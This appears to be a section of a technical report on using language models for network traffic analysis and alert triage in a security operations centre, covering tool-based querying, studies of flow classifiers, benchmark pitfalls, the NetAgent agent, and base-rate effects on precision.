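The researchers in the Gosálvez-White study used a program to produce the reference answers, so it answered all nineteen questions exactly. A SOC doesn't need a model to read the packets for questions like these. The model can instead turn the analyst's question into a query, let tshark or a script run it on the capture, and explain the result in plain words. *NetAgent* (2026), an agent for traffic analysis, also leaves parsing captures to programs.

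For the ten-packet trace, an analyst might ask how many connections 10.0.0.5 tried to open. The model could write this command:

```
tshark -r trace.pcapng -Y "tcp.flags.syn==1 && tcp.flags.ack==0" \
  -T fields -e tcp.stream | sort -u | wc -l
```

The filter keeps the packets that have a SYN but no ACK, which are the client's opening packets. The field `tcp.stream` is a number tshark gives to each connection, based on both addresses and both ports. The last part removes duplicate numbers and counts the rest. The result is 4, and the count would be just as reliable for a trace of a million packets. The model receives only the output, so the capture no longer has to fit in the context window.

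There is good evidence that models can reason well from totals that a program has computed. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require counting distinct items and then drawing a conclusion. Given exact totals, Gemma 4 answered all of them correctly. Song and colleagues also built a small approximate counter that runs alongside the model. On 174 questions, accuracy with the counter was higher than when the model read the full text, by 63 percentage points for a Qwen model and 56 for Gemma.

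Tests on real captures are also encouraging. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models 87 questions about eight network incidents and let them run tools such as tshark. Average scores across the three difficulty levels ranged from 85% to 93% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some questions have public solutions that the models may have learned in training, although the researchers reworded the questions to reduce this risk. GPT-5 also correctly answered 17 of 20 questions about incidents published after its training data ended.

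Older models did poorly even with tools. Llama 3.1 70B scored 17.5% on the easy network questions, 15% on the medium ones and zero on the hard ones. Across all the tasks in the benchmark, it often repeated the same command until it ran out of turns. These scores are not comparable with those of Gosálvez-White and colleagues because the questions differ. Still, a model clearly has to be able to use the tools it is given.

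Even among the better models, GPT-5 answered every question correctly in only one of the eight network incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only two. The main causes of error included wrong commands and early mistakes that led to wrong answers later. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious document from the capture cannot answer any of the later questions about that document.

A command that runs but computes something slightly different from what the analyst wanted is more dangerous than one that fails, because an error message is easy to notice. If the model leaves out `sort -u` in the command above, the result is 5, because 10.0.0.5 tried twice to reach 10.0.0.21. A script that counts completed handshakes might look for a SYN followed by any packet with an ACK but no SYN. It would count two in the ten-packet trace, because the refusal in packet 3 also carries an ACK. An analyst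 may trust these numbers too much because they come from a program.

An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the filter was wrong. If the model searches for web traffic on port 8080 when the site uses port 80, tshark finds nothing and reports no error. The model may then write that the machine made no web requests. A sensible check is to also run a broader query, such as one that counts all packets from the machine.

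A model can also get facts wrong because of how it finds information. Rahman, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Framework for Cyber Incident Analysis from Network Packets*, tested four small models on captures from two pieces of malware. They asked for the infected machine's IP address, hardware address, name and user account, for a total of eight answers per model. With only a general summary of the capture, each model got two right. When a search program fetched relevant details, the best two models got five. With a different search component, most models fell back to two. A few fixed queries could find these details if the capture contains them.

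The model can also misdescribe a correct result. Suppose the script finds that three of four connections failed. The model might report three failed logins, although nobody in the trace got as far as entering a password. It might also add that the machine was scanning the network, which is a plausible judgement, but the analyst should see it separately from the finding that three connections failed.

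The simplest protection is to keep the query with the answer and have the program print the matching packet numbers as well as the total. In the ten-packet trace, the list for failed handshakes would be packets 1, 4 and 6, the first packet of each failed connection. An analyst can look up three packets in a minute. For a long list, checking a few entries shows whether the query finds the right kind of packet, but not which packets it missed. The SOC can test for such gaps by first running the query on a small capture with known answers. It can also save the queries that pass, so that the model reuses them for common questions and writes new ones only when necessary.

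## Deciding whether traffic is malicious

An analyst can check a packet count by running a query, but a verdict that a connection is malicious is harder to check because the flow record of an attack can look the same as that of a harmless connection. To get such verdicts from language models, researchers have asked a model with no special training about a flow record, trained a model on labelled traffic, and let a model run traffic-analysis programs and judge the results.

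Each of these has to compete with conventional classifiers, which learn from tables of numbers and have done this work for years. A decision tree sorts a flow by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it lasted more than a second. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' mistakes. These programs run fast on an ordinary processor, so a language model needs a clear advantage to justify the extra computation.

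### Asking a model about one flow

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, tested the simplest approach on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of harmless traffic and nine families of attack. A program turned each flow record into a short text that gave the protocol, the duration, the packet rate, the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received and a few timing values. It then put warning flags in front of the text. One flag marked very lopsided traffic, another a high packet rate, and others marked odd connection timings or rarely used services. An invented flow in this style might read:

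```
FLAGS: asymmetry_high, pkt_rate_high, short_burst
udp, service unknown, 2 packets in 0.00001 s,
200,000 packets/s, bytes sent/received: 201
```

Fixed rules set the flags, so the model received part of the judgement ready-made.

The researchers also restricted what the model could write. It had to give a verdict, "attack" or "benign", and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an attack was. This keeps the model from writing prose that a program cannot score. In some runs they ignored the verdict and raised an alert whenever the number reached a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a small separate sample.

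Without these aids, the models scored the same as if they had given every flow the same answer. Mistral 7B classified about 9% of the flows in its test correctly, and Qwen 2.5 3B about 45.5%. These scores reflect the mix of flows in the sample, not the models' judgement.

The table shows what happened with the flags added. The false positive rates follow from the published counts and scores.

| Flows tested | Model and method | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
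|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions and flags | 85% | 29% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | Qwen 3B, flags, examples, tuned threshold | 66% | 27% | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | Qwen 2.5 7B, flags | 34% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 1,700 | Qwen, flags, threshold tuned on 300 other flows | 100% | 88% | 0.69 |

The apparent recovery in the last row came with false alarms on 750 of the 851 harmless flows. A detector that flagged all 1,700 flows would have an F1 of 0.67. Tuning for F1 on a sample that is half attacks rewards this behaviour, because false alarms lower the score only slightly. On a real network, where attacks are rare, nearly all alerts would be false.

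Rehman and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the test grows. Test size cannot be the direct cause, because the model classifies each flow separately. A larger sample may include more kinds of traffic that the flags do not cover, and the models and prompts also changed between runs. Chance explains only part of the drop. With 102 attacks in the smallest test, the 85% recall could easily have been anything from 77% to 91%, but not 34%. The small test probably combined a favorable sample with a favorable prompt, and the larger tests are a better guide to performance.

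The researchers scored the models only on telling "attack" from "benign", so the results do not show which of the nine families the models missed. They also examined individual errors. Before they tuned the threshold, the models tended to miss attacks that set off few flags. After tuning, typical false alarms were short, lopsided bursts of UDP traffic like the invented flow above. The models seem to have relied heavily on the flags, and a few lines of code could count flags just as well.

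XGBoost did far better than the language models. Trained on the dataset's 175,341 labelled training flows, it had a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% on the official test file. The comparison is a little unfair, because the language models had a couple of labelled examples at most. This difference could matter to an organisation with no labelled traffic of its own. However, even the tuned threshold needed 300 labelled flows, and someone had to study the data to choose the cut-offs for the flags. The language models were also slow, processing a few hundred to a few thousand flows an hour on one graphics processor.

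An earlier test by Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2024), *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*, had similar results. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B flow records as plain pairs of field name and value, without flags, and asked for a 1 or a 0. They averaged recall across the attack and harmless classes, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 53% on one dataset and 51% on another. Llama 3 did no better than guessing on one dataset and worse on the other, at 41%. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised Llama 3's average recall to at most 59%, after 50,000 examples. The model also took 14 milliseconds per flow, about 7,000 times as long as a random forest.

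Llama 3 performed poorly partly because it misread the fields. In one record it mistook protocol number 139 for NetBIOS, a Windows networking service that uses port 139. A model can confuse a port number with a protocol number and still give a fluent explanation for its verdict.

The models in both studies are old, and all but GPT-4 are small. A current model would surely confuse fewer field names. But it would still receive only one flow at a time, and many attacks are visible only across many flows. For example, a single record can't show that a machine has tried a thousand ports or contacted the same server every minute for days.

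### Training a model on labelled traffic

Fine-tuned models do much better than Houssel and colleagues' results suggest. Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, used recordings from a laboratory with 105 household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. They converted the recordings to Zeek connection logs and kept four kinds of traffic: harmless, flooding attacks, scanning, and the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. To keep the models from memorising particular machines, they removed times, addresses and ports. Each flow then became a line of fifteen values. An invented example in the same format:

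```
tcp - 0.002 0 0 REJ F T 0 Sr 1 52 1 40 (empty)
```

This connection was refused. The code Sr means the client asked to connect and the server sent a reset, and REJ is Zeek's label for the refusal. The remaining numbers include the duration and the bytes and packets sent by each side.

The researchers chose language models that are tiny by current standards, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 3.2 1B, because they wanted a detector that could run on cheap hardware near the devices. They trained every model on the same 50,000 flows of each kind and tested it on 10,000 others. The table shows the results for separating harmless traffic from attacks.

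| Model | F1 | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.970 | 1,556,420 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 221 |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned | 0.962 | 161 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 76,997 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.945 | 104 |

The models differ little in accuracy but greatly in speed. A site with 10,000 new flows a second would need 46 copies of GPT-2, each on its own graphics card, while XGBoost would use less than 1% of the capacity of the researchers' server. XGBoost also used a quarter of a megabyte of disk space and needed no graphics card. Llama 3.2, the largest of the language models, used 3.9 gigabytes of graphics memory and came last.

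Small differences in error rates add up over a day of traffic. In a run with 10,000 training flows of each kind, XGBoost missed 3.3% of the attacks and flagged about 1.7% of the harmless flows. GPT-Neo missed 3.8% and flagged 2.6%. At those rates, a million harmless flows would produce about 17,000 false alarms with XGBoost and 26,000 with GPT-Neo. Most of GPT-Neo's errors were between harmless traffic and scanning.

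A GPT-2 trained from random starting values, without first learning from English text, had an F1 of 0.962, against 0.964 for the pretrained version. Knowledge of attacks learned from internet text evidently played almost no part here. The fine-tuned model works as another classifier for tables, but it needs a lot of computation.

Language models would be expected to have an advantage on text, and *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection* (Bui, Boffa and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The study used 2.06 million events that firewalls recorded at the researchers' own site and at customers' sites between May and October 2023. Each event included readable packet contents, such as the text of a web request. The task was to sort events into five levels, which included successful attacks, failed attempts and false alarms. A firewall rule had already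 flagged every event, so the task is closer to triage than to detection.

Prompting alone failed here too. On 100 events, 20 from each of five levels, GPT-4 got 45% right, and four smaller models got between 27% and 33%. Of the 20 false alarms, GPT-4 recognised 8 and called 9 successful attacks. It also called 17 of the 20 failed attempts successful. The models did worse when they were given the firewall's name for the event, because an alarming name made a false alarm look real.

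They then fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that labels text rather than generating it. They compared it with the best of more than 50 conventional classifiers and with a method that copies the label of the most similar past event. The table shows average recall across the five levels as percentages. The first column gives results for a random split of the events. For the other columns, they trained the models only on events before a certain date and tested them on later ones.

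| Method | Random split | Trained up to 21 August | Trained up to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar past event | 82% | 82% | 62% |
| Best conventional classifier | 88% | 88% | 68% |
| BERT | 88% | 92% | 73% |
| BERT, given the firewall's event name | 98% | 98% | 79% |

Many new kinds of events appeared in mid-August, so the six days between the two dates made a large difference. Models that had trained on some of these events performed well for the next seven weeks, while the others lost around 15 to 20 points. The headline result of more than 95% holds only when BERT also receives the firewall's name for the event. The firewall's rules have already done much of the detection by then, so the result doesn't show that BERT could replace them.

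BERT outperformed the conventional classifiers by about 5 points on average, and by more in the tests that kept the data in chronological order. Bigger models did not help. Mistral 7B, about 60 times the size of BERT, scored the same. BERT's advantage depends on readable packet contents, so it does not apply to most encrypted traffic unless the organisation decrypts it first.

### Why benchmark scores run high

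The mid-August drop shows that testing a detector on data later than its training data can give a very different result from testing on a random split. Most published detectors have been tested only on random splits, which are easier. In a survey that Bui and colleagues cite, 57% of machine-learning studies in security let information from the future leak into training, and 47% tested only in a laboratory.

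Wrong labels are common in CICIDS2017, the dataset that Gosálvez-White and colleagues used. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced several errors to the program that produced its flow records. A TCP connection closes with an exchange of a few packets, but the program ended the flow at the first of them. The remaining packets became a separate flow, which could carry an attack label even though it contained no attack. To correct this and other faults, they had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the traffic. A detector that scores 99% on the original dataset has partly learned to reproduce these faults.

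Another problem is shortcuts, which are features that identify attacks in the dataset but would not do so elsewhere. If all the attacks in a test network come from one machine, a model can get a perfect score by learning that machine's address. Times can also be shortcuts, since laboratories tend to run their attacks on a schedule. Mehavilla and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies of language models as detectors and found that six had left addresses, ports or times in the input. They could not tell whether two others had.

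Removing these fields still leaves some shortcuts. In the household-device recordings, all of the Mirai traffic was UDP, and 99.8% of its flows had the same connection state, an attempt with no reply. A rule that checked only protocol and connection state would catch almost all of it. The rule would also flag any harmless UDP message that went unanswered, but this would lower its score only slightly because the test has equal numbers of each kind of traffic. High scores on such data are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what a botnet does.

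Encrypted traffic has a subtler version of the problem. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) re-examined models that learn from raw packets in the way BERT learns from text, some with reported accuracies of up to 98%. If a researcher splits a dataset packet by packet, some packets of a connection end up in the training set and others in the test set. TCP numbers the bytes it sends from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar numbers. A model can match a test packet to its neighbours from training and copy their label without learning anything about the application or the attack. When Zhao and colleagues removed such shortcuts, the models performed poorly. According to *ProtoTab* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted traffic, representative models lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy in such reassessments.

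The remedy is to put each connection, and preferably each day and network, entirely in either the training set or the test set. Even then, a detector faces distribution shift on a new network, because the applications, users and attackers differ. The clearest numbers on this come from *NetAgent*, which reports F1 scores as high as 0.98 or 0.99 for the better of 28 other systems trained on various datasets. When these systems were trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CIC-IDS2017 (the same dataset as CICIDS2017), using only kinds of attack that occur in both, none reached an F1 above 0.0304.

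That score is so low that a detector that flags every flow would beat it once attacks make up more than about 1.5% of the traffic. The drop may partly come from how the data was converted between two datasets with different feature sets, so the real loss on a new network could be smaller. Even so, an organisation cannot predict from a 99% score on one benchmark how the detector will do on its own traffic.

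### Knowing about an attack and measuring it

A language model could in principle suffer less from this problem, because it knows about attacks from books and reports and does not depend on one dataset's statistics. The NetAgent team tested whether this knowledge is enough, using recorded traffic from Tinba, malware that steals banking logins. An infected machine regularly contacts the malware operator's server for instructions, which is known as command-and-control traffic or beaconing. Tinba generates long lists of domain names for reaching the server, so that defenders cannot cut it off by blocking one name.

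Five language models, working without tools, identified at most three of the 1,000 malicious connections in the recordings. They also reported attacks that the recordings did not contain. In a separate test on web attacks, all five did poorly, and their F1 scores fell below 50% when the researchers mixed in traffic from another network.

NetAgent's developers call the cause a semantic gap. A model may have learned that malware contacts its server at regular intervals and still be unable to find that regularity in a capture, because the capture only lists times. In an invented example, two machines each open six connections in five minutes.

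| Machine | Connection times (seconds) | Gaps (seconds) | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0, 61, 119, 180, 242, 300 | 61, 58, 61, 62, 58 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Someone browsing | 0, 2, 3, 45, 46, 300 | 2, 1, 42, 1, 254 | 60 | 98 |

The number of connections and the average gap are identical, so only the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary, separates the two. In a table this short, a person can see the pattern in the second column. In a real capture, the six lines would be scattered among many thousands, and the model would have to find them, put them in order, subtract each time from the next and compare the results. Models make mistakes even when counting a few hundred items, so it is not surprising that they fail at this.

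If the analyst groups connections by site name, Tinba's changing names leave only one connection in each group, so there are no gaps to measure. Grouping by the machine that opened the connections restores the regular timing, but mixes it with everything else the machine was doing. Many harmless programs, such as those that check for new mail, also connect at regular intervals. A detector therefore needs a second clue, perhaps that the exchanges are small and nobody else in the organisation contacts the server.

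Once someone has decided what to measure, a program can do the arithmetic in a moment. This suggests having the language model choose what to measure and a program calculate the results.

### An agent with traffic-analysis tools

NetAgent applies this idea with three copies of a language model, GPT-5.5 in the main tests. The first, the decision maker, turns the analyst's question into an objective, such as finding machines that contact an unknown server at regular intervals. The second, the planner, breaks the objective into steps, and the third, the executor, writes and runs Python code for each step. The decision maker then reads the results and either answers the question or sets another objective, for up to 30 rounds.

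The planner does not work from raw packets. Programs first turn the capture into a table with one row per flow and more than 50 columns, among them packet lengths, gaps between packets and counts of connection attempts. The planner also receives up to ten rules from a knowledge base that describes attacks in terms of these columns. The rule for cryptomining, in which an intruder uses a stolen machine to earn cryptocurrency, looks like this:

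```
duration > 600 s  and  mean packet length < 200 bytes
and  mean gap between packets > 5 s   →   cryptomining
```

An idle remote login session could easily meet all three conditions, so a rule like this can only flag flows for the agent to examine further.

The executor can call 157 tools, including packet parsers, programs that measure regularity, and conventional classifiers such as random forests. When classifiers disagree, the decision maker compares their output with the rules and the traffic statistics. Ordinary programs therefore do much of the detection, and the language model chooses among them and weighs their results.

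The table gives F1 scores from the tests most relevant to intrusion detection. Single-task systems are built for one kind of detection, and multi-task systems for several.

| Test | NetAgent | Best single-task system | Best multi-task system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.95% | 99.2% | 99.55% |
| CIC-IDS2017, others trained on UNSW-NB15 | 90.04% | 2.74% | 3.04% |
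| CIC-IDS2017 with added backbone traffic | 95.1% | about 24% | about 25% |

When the test traffic resembles the training traffic, the agent has almost no advantage. A plain random forest reached 98% on CIC-IDS2017, and on the related CIC-IDS2018 dataset gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, tied with the agent at 99.99%. The developers also trained a single random forest on the features that the best competing system used for each task, and it came within two points of the best result every time. Choosing good features apparently matters much more than the choice of classifier.

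The agent's lead appears when conditions change. For the last row, the researchers added real traffic from a Japanese backbone link as harmless background, at five times the volume of the test set. The other systems sorted this unfamiliar traffic into their existing categories and raised a very large number of false alarms. The agent lost only about five points. The test assumes that the backbone traffic contained no attacks, which is unlikely for a public internet link. A system that correctly flagged a port scan there would lose points, but this can hardly explain a drop of 75 points.

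The system needs a strong language model. With Qwen3.5 9B in all three roles, it scored 77% on CIC-IDS2017, well below the random forest. A simpler agent with the same tools and GPT-5.5 scored 75% because it usually called at most three tools before reaching a conclusion. Access to the tools was not enough on its own, so good planning evidently contributed a lot.

### How new was the unseen dataset?

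The 90% on CIC-IDS2017 is the paper's most important result because it suggests that an agent could work on a network it was never trained for. However, CIC-IDS2017 was unseen data mainly for the competing systems.

NetAgent's tools and rules come from more than 50 published papers on traffic analysis, many of which used the same public datasets as the tests. To check that a tool worked, the developers reproduced its source paper's results, on the original data where possible. For web attacks that data was CIC-IDS2017 itself, on which the rebuilt tools scored 99.95%. Rules from the same literature may contain thresholds fitted to this dataset, which would give the agent information about the test network even if it has never opened the files.

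In experiments that removed one component at a time, the agent lost 5 points without the knowledge base when it still had classifiers to fall back on, and 69 points when it had no labelled data to train them on. An agent on an unfamiliar network also lacks labelled data, so nearly all of its ability depends on rules from the papers.

The planner's instructions also raise the question of whether the agent trained on labels from the dataset used to test it on unseen data. They explain how to handle CICIDS2017's split label files, and tell the agent to match the labels to flows and train several classifiers on 80% of the labeled flows. This is normal for a benchmark in which every system trains on part of the dataset, but it would defeat the purpose of a test on unseen data. The description of that test mentions training only for the other systems, and the agent's score of 90%, well below its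 usual 99.95%, suggests that it did not simply train on the answers. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it did.

GPT-5.5 may also have learned about the dataset during training. CICIDS2017 has been public for years, and its documentation and many tutorials describe which attacks happened on which day and from which machines. A model that recognises the dataset from a file name could use that information, and the result would not reveal it.

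Despite these problems, the advantage on unfamiliar traffic is probably real. The other systems also came from the published literature, and the simpler agent had the same tools but did far worse in the ordinary tests. Still, the 90% is better read as an upper estimate. A fairer test would use traffic recorded after GPT-5.5's training data ended, on a network that appears in none of the 50 papers, with neutral file names and labels that the agent cannot reach. It would also include some attacks that no rule in the knowledge base covers. The developers acknowledge that the agent has to fall back on general classifiers and anomaly detectors for those.

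Even a better-tested version would be impractical for monitoring every connection, because each round needs several calls to a large model and a question can take many rounds. The developers expect an organisation to keep its fast detectors for continuous monitoring and to put specific questions to the agent. When the agent confirms an attack, it can write a rule that an ordinary intrusion detection system then applies to all later traffic at full speed. An analyst can read the rule and run it on a week of old traffic before switching it on, which is much easier than judging the agent's verdicts one by one.

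## What error rates mean on a real network

Researchers often test detectors on samples in which about half of the items are attacks. Attacks are much rarer on a working network, so a detector with the same recall and false positive rate raises far more false alarms for each attack it finds. The increase depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are real attacks.

### From recall to precision

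Suppose a detector examines N items. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, it flags r × b × N attacks and f × (1 − b) × N harmless items. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
```

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert. In the earlier example of 1,000 connections, b was 10%, r was 80% and f was 5%, so precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

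The rule is easier to apply with odds. In that example there was one attack for every nine harmless connections. An alert multiplies these odds by r / f, here 16, giving 16 to 9, or the same 64% chance of an attack. The ratio r / f depends on the detector, and the starting odds depend on the network. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate can multiply the odds by at most 100. If only one item in 50,000 is an attack, at most about 0.2% of that detector's alerts will be real attacks.

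Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the rule to a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alerts to be real. If recall fell to 70% at that false positive rate, about 58% of the alerts would still be real. The false positive rate therefore limits such a detector much more than recall does. The title refers to the common mistake of ignoring the base rate. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000, yet someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

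Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alerts being false. No experiments on security staff existed at the time, so the assumption rests on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in the alarm well before half of its alerts were false.

### Twenty attacks in a million flows

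If an organisation has 1,000,000 flows a day and 20 are malicious, the same base rate as Axelsson's, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds 19 of the 20. It also flags 1% of the other 999,980 flows, or about 10,000. Precision is 19 / 10,019, about 0.19%, so analysts would read about 527 alerts for each malicious flow it found. At five minutes an alert, reading them all would take more than 800 hours a day, or about 100 analysts.

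The detector's F1 on this network is 0.004. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, it would be 0.97, about as good as the best result on the household-device traffic. XGBoost flagged about 1.7% of the harmless flows in one of those tests, so the assumed false-positive rate of 1% is not pessimistic.

The table shows what a lower false positive rate would do, with recall still at 95%.

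| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real attacks found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% |

The detector's "harmless" verdicts are almost always right, mainly because malicious flows are so rare. Only one of the 989,981 flows it does not flag is malicious, so these verdicts are right 99.9999% of the time, but a program that called every flow harmless would be right 99.998% of the time.

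These numbers are calculated flow by flow, but in practice both attacks and false alarms come in groups. If the 20 malicious flows belong to two intrusions, the SOC only has to notice one flow from each. The benefit is smaller than it seems, because a detector that misses one flow of an attack will probably miss similar ones. Thousands of false alarms may also come from a single backup program, and one exception for that program would remove them all. A SOC that groups alerts by machine and cause can do better than the table suggests, but it still has to close a gap of several hundredfold.

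### A thousand alerts

Attacks make up a larger share of the alerts in triage than of raw traffic, because rules have already picked out the suspicious items. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 40 are real attacks, and a language model sorts them with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate. It marks 38 of the real attacks as serious, along with 96 of the 960 false alarms. It dismisses the other 866 alerts, including two real attacks.

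Precision is 38 / 134, or 28%. The false positive rate is ten times higher than in the raw-traffic case, but precision is about 150 times higher, entirely because the base rate is higher.

Such a model could be very useful for ordering the queue. If the analysts have time for 400 alerts a day and take them in random order, they will read about 16 of the 40 real ones. If they first read the 134 that the model marked and then 266 of the others, they will read 38 or 39 of the real ones. The two attacks that the model did not mark may have to wait, but they remain in the queue.

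If the model closes the 866 alerts itself, analysts never see about two real attacks a day, or 730 a year. The detection rules caught these attacks, so the SOC would be discarding evidence it already had. At these error rates, letting the model order the queue is reasonable, but letting it close alerts that nobody reads is hard to justify. Using it to watch raw traffic would be worse still, since even a 1% false positive rate produced 10,000 false alarms there.

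These numbers depend on the assumption that 4% of alerts are real. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The table changes only this base rate and keeps the model's recall and false positive rate fixed.

| Real attacks per 1,000 alerts | Marked as serious: real | Marked as serious: false | Precision | Real attacks dismissed |
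|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 38 | 96 | 28% | 2 |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% | 10 |

At the lowest base rate, nearly everything the model marks as serious is a false alarm, but it dismisses a real attack once in 200 days. At the highest base rate, its warnings are mostly right, but it dismisses ten real attacks a day. A SOC that measures the share of dismissed alerts that were real attacks in a quiet month may therefore get a misleadingly low figure. During a break-in, one intruder can set off dozens of alerts in an hour, so the base rate rises when a wrong dismissal matters most.

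### The cost of a miss

An alert is worth reading if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the cost of reading it. In the triage case, 2 of the 866 dismissed alerts were real, or about 0.23%. If reading one costs $10 of an analyst's time, reading all 866 costs $8,660 and finds two attacks. This pays if a missed attack costs more than $4,330 on average.

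Few organisations know what a missed attack costs them on average. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. If one missed attack in 1,000 led to a breach of that size, the average miss would cost $4,880, and analysts should read the alerts the model dismisses. At one in 2,000, the average miss would cost $2,440, and it would be cheaper to let the model close those alerts. Hardly any SOC can estimate this probability to within a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every real attack they read, which is optimistic for people reading their 800th alert of the day.

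The SOC can also change the model's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 30%. Each day, the model would produce 288 false alarms instead of 96, at an extra cost of $1,920, and catch 1.6 more attacks, or $1,200 per additional attack caught. If a missed attack costs several thousand dollars, the lower threshold is worth the extra cost, even though it reduces precision and F1. Rehman and colleagues chose their threshold for the best F1, which does not account for these costs.

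The harm from an error also varies by alert. A missed attack on an administrator's account is probably far worse than one on the guest Wi-Fi. A SOC could reasonably let a model close alerts from the guest network, where the base rate is low and a miss does little harm, and have people review every alert about administrator accounts.

### What a stated confidence means

A model can give a probability with its verdict, such as a 90% chance of attack. That probability is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 items that receive it turn out to be attacks. A language model usually generates the probability as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches the actual frequency. In the Wi-Fi tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the same confidence for easy and hard cases.

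Rehman and colleagues call their choice of threshold calibration, but a threshold only determines which scores raise an alert. A model that gives every attack 0.9 and every harmless flow 0.8 would separate the two perfectly with a threshold of 0.85, but its scores would be badly wrong as probabilities.

Even a calibrated probability depends on the base rate. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a sample that is half attacks, and it gives an alert a 90% probability of being an attack. Those odds are 9 to 1, and the starting odds were even, so the evidence multiplied the odds by 9. In the triage case the starting odds are 1 to 24, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 24, or a probability of 27%. For a flow in the raw-traffic case, it gives about 0.02%.

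A SOC can calibrate a model using the SOC's past alerts. It runs the model on a few thousand alerts whose outcome it knows, groups them by the probability the model gave, and counts how many in each group were real. If 30 out of 100 alerts marked 95% were real, the SOC reads 95% as 30%. Two common refinements are Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to these results, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. A new model or prompt, or a major change in the network, can make the calibration out of date.

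Checking dismissed alerts takes large samples. If an analyst rereads 100 of the 866 dismissed alerts, there is a 78% chance that the sample will include neither of the two real attacks. To be 95% confident that fewer than one dismissed alert in 1,000 is real, the SOC would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no attacks.

### Why two runs can disagree

According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output so that it does not always give the same response. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. If "attack" has a probability of 60% and "benign" 40%, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. Most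 services have a setting that reduces the randomness and makes the answers more consistent, but a model that always picks "attack" in this case is no more certain than before.

Running the model several times helps only if its errors differ between runs. If each run misses a random 5% of attacks, a majority vote of three runs would miss only about 0.7%. But if the model misses a certain kind of attack every time, because the alert lacks some information or the model misinterprets a field, all three runs will give the same wrong answer. In the Wi-Fi tests, majority voting made the diagnoses worse because many runs made the same cautious mistake.

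A SOC could instead keep an alert open if any of three runs classified it as an attack. In the triage case, if the errors were independent, almost no real attacks would be lost, but the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 27%, or from 96 false alarms a day to 260. Some of the model's misses will surely repeat across runs, so the real gain in detection would be smaller. Disagreement between runs is probably most useful as a reason to send an alert to a person.

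### Why few learned detectors reached operation

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why security teams rarely used anomaly detectors, which use machine learning to look for abnormal traffic, although researchers had published many of them. Machine learning works best when it has examples of everything it has to recognise, but an anomaly detector learns mainly from normal traffic and has to find attacks that are missing from its examples. The "closed world" is the assumption that the examples cover all the possibilities, which does not hold on a real network.

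Sommer and Paxson also compared the consequences of errors in intrusion detection with those in other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spam filter that lets through an unwanted message causes a small annoyance. In intrusion detection, a false alarm uses up expensive analyst time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. They cited Axelsson's argument that even a very small false positive rate can make a detector unusable.

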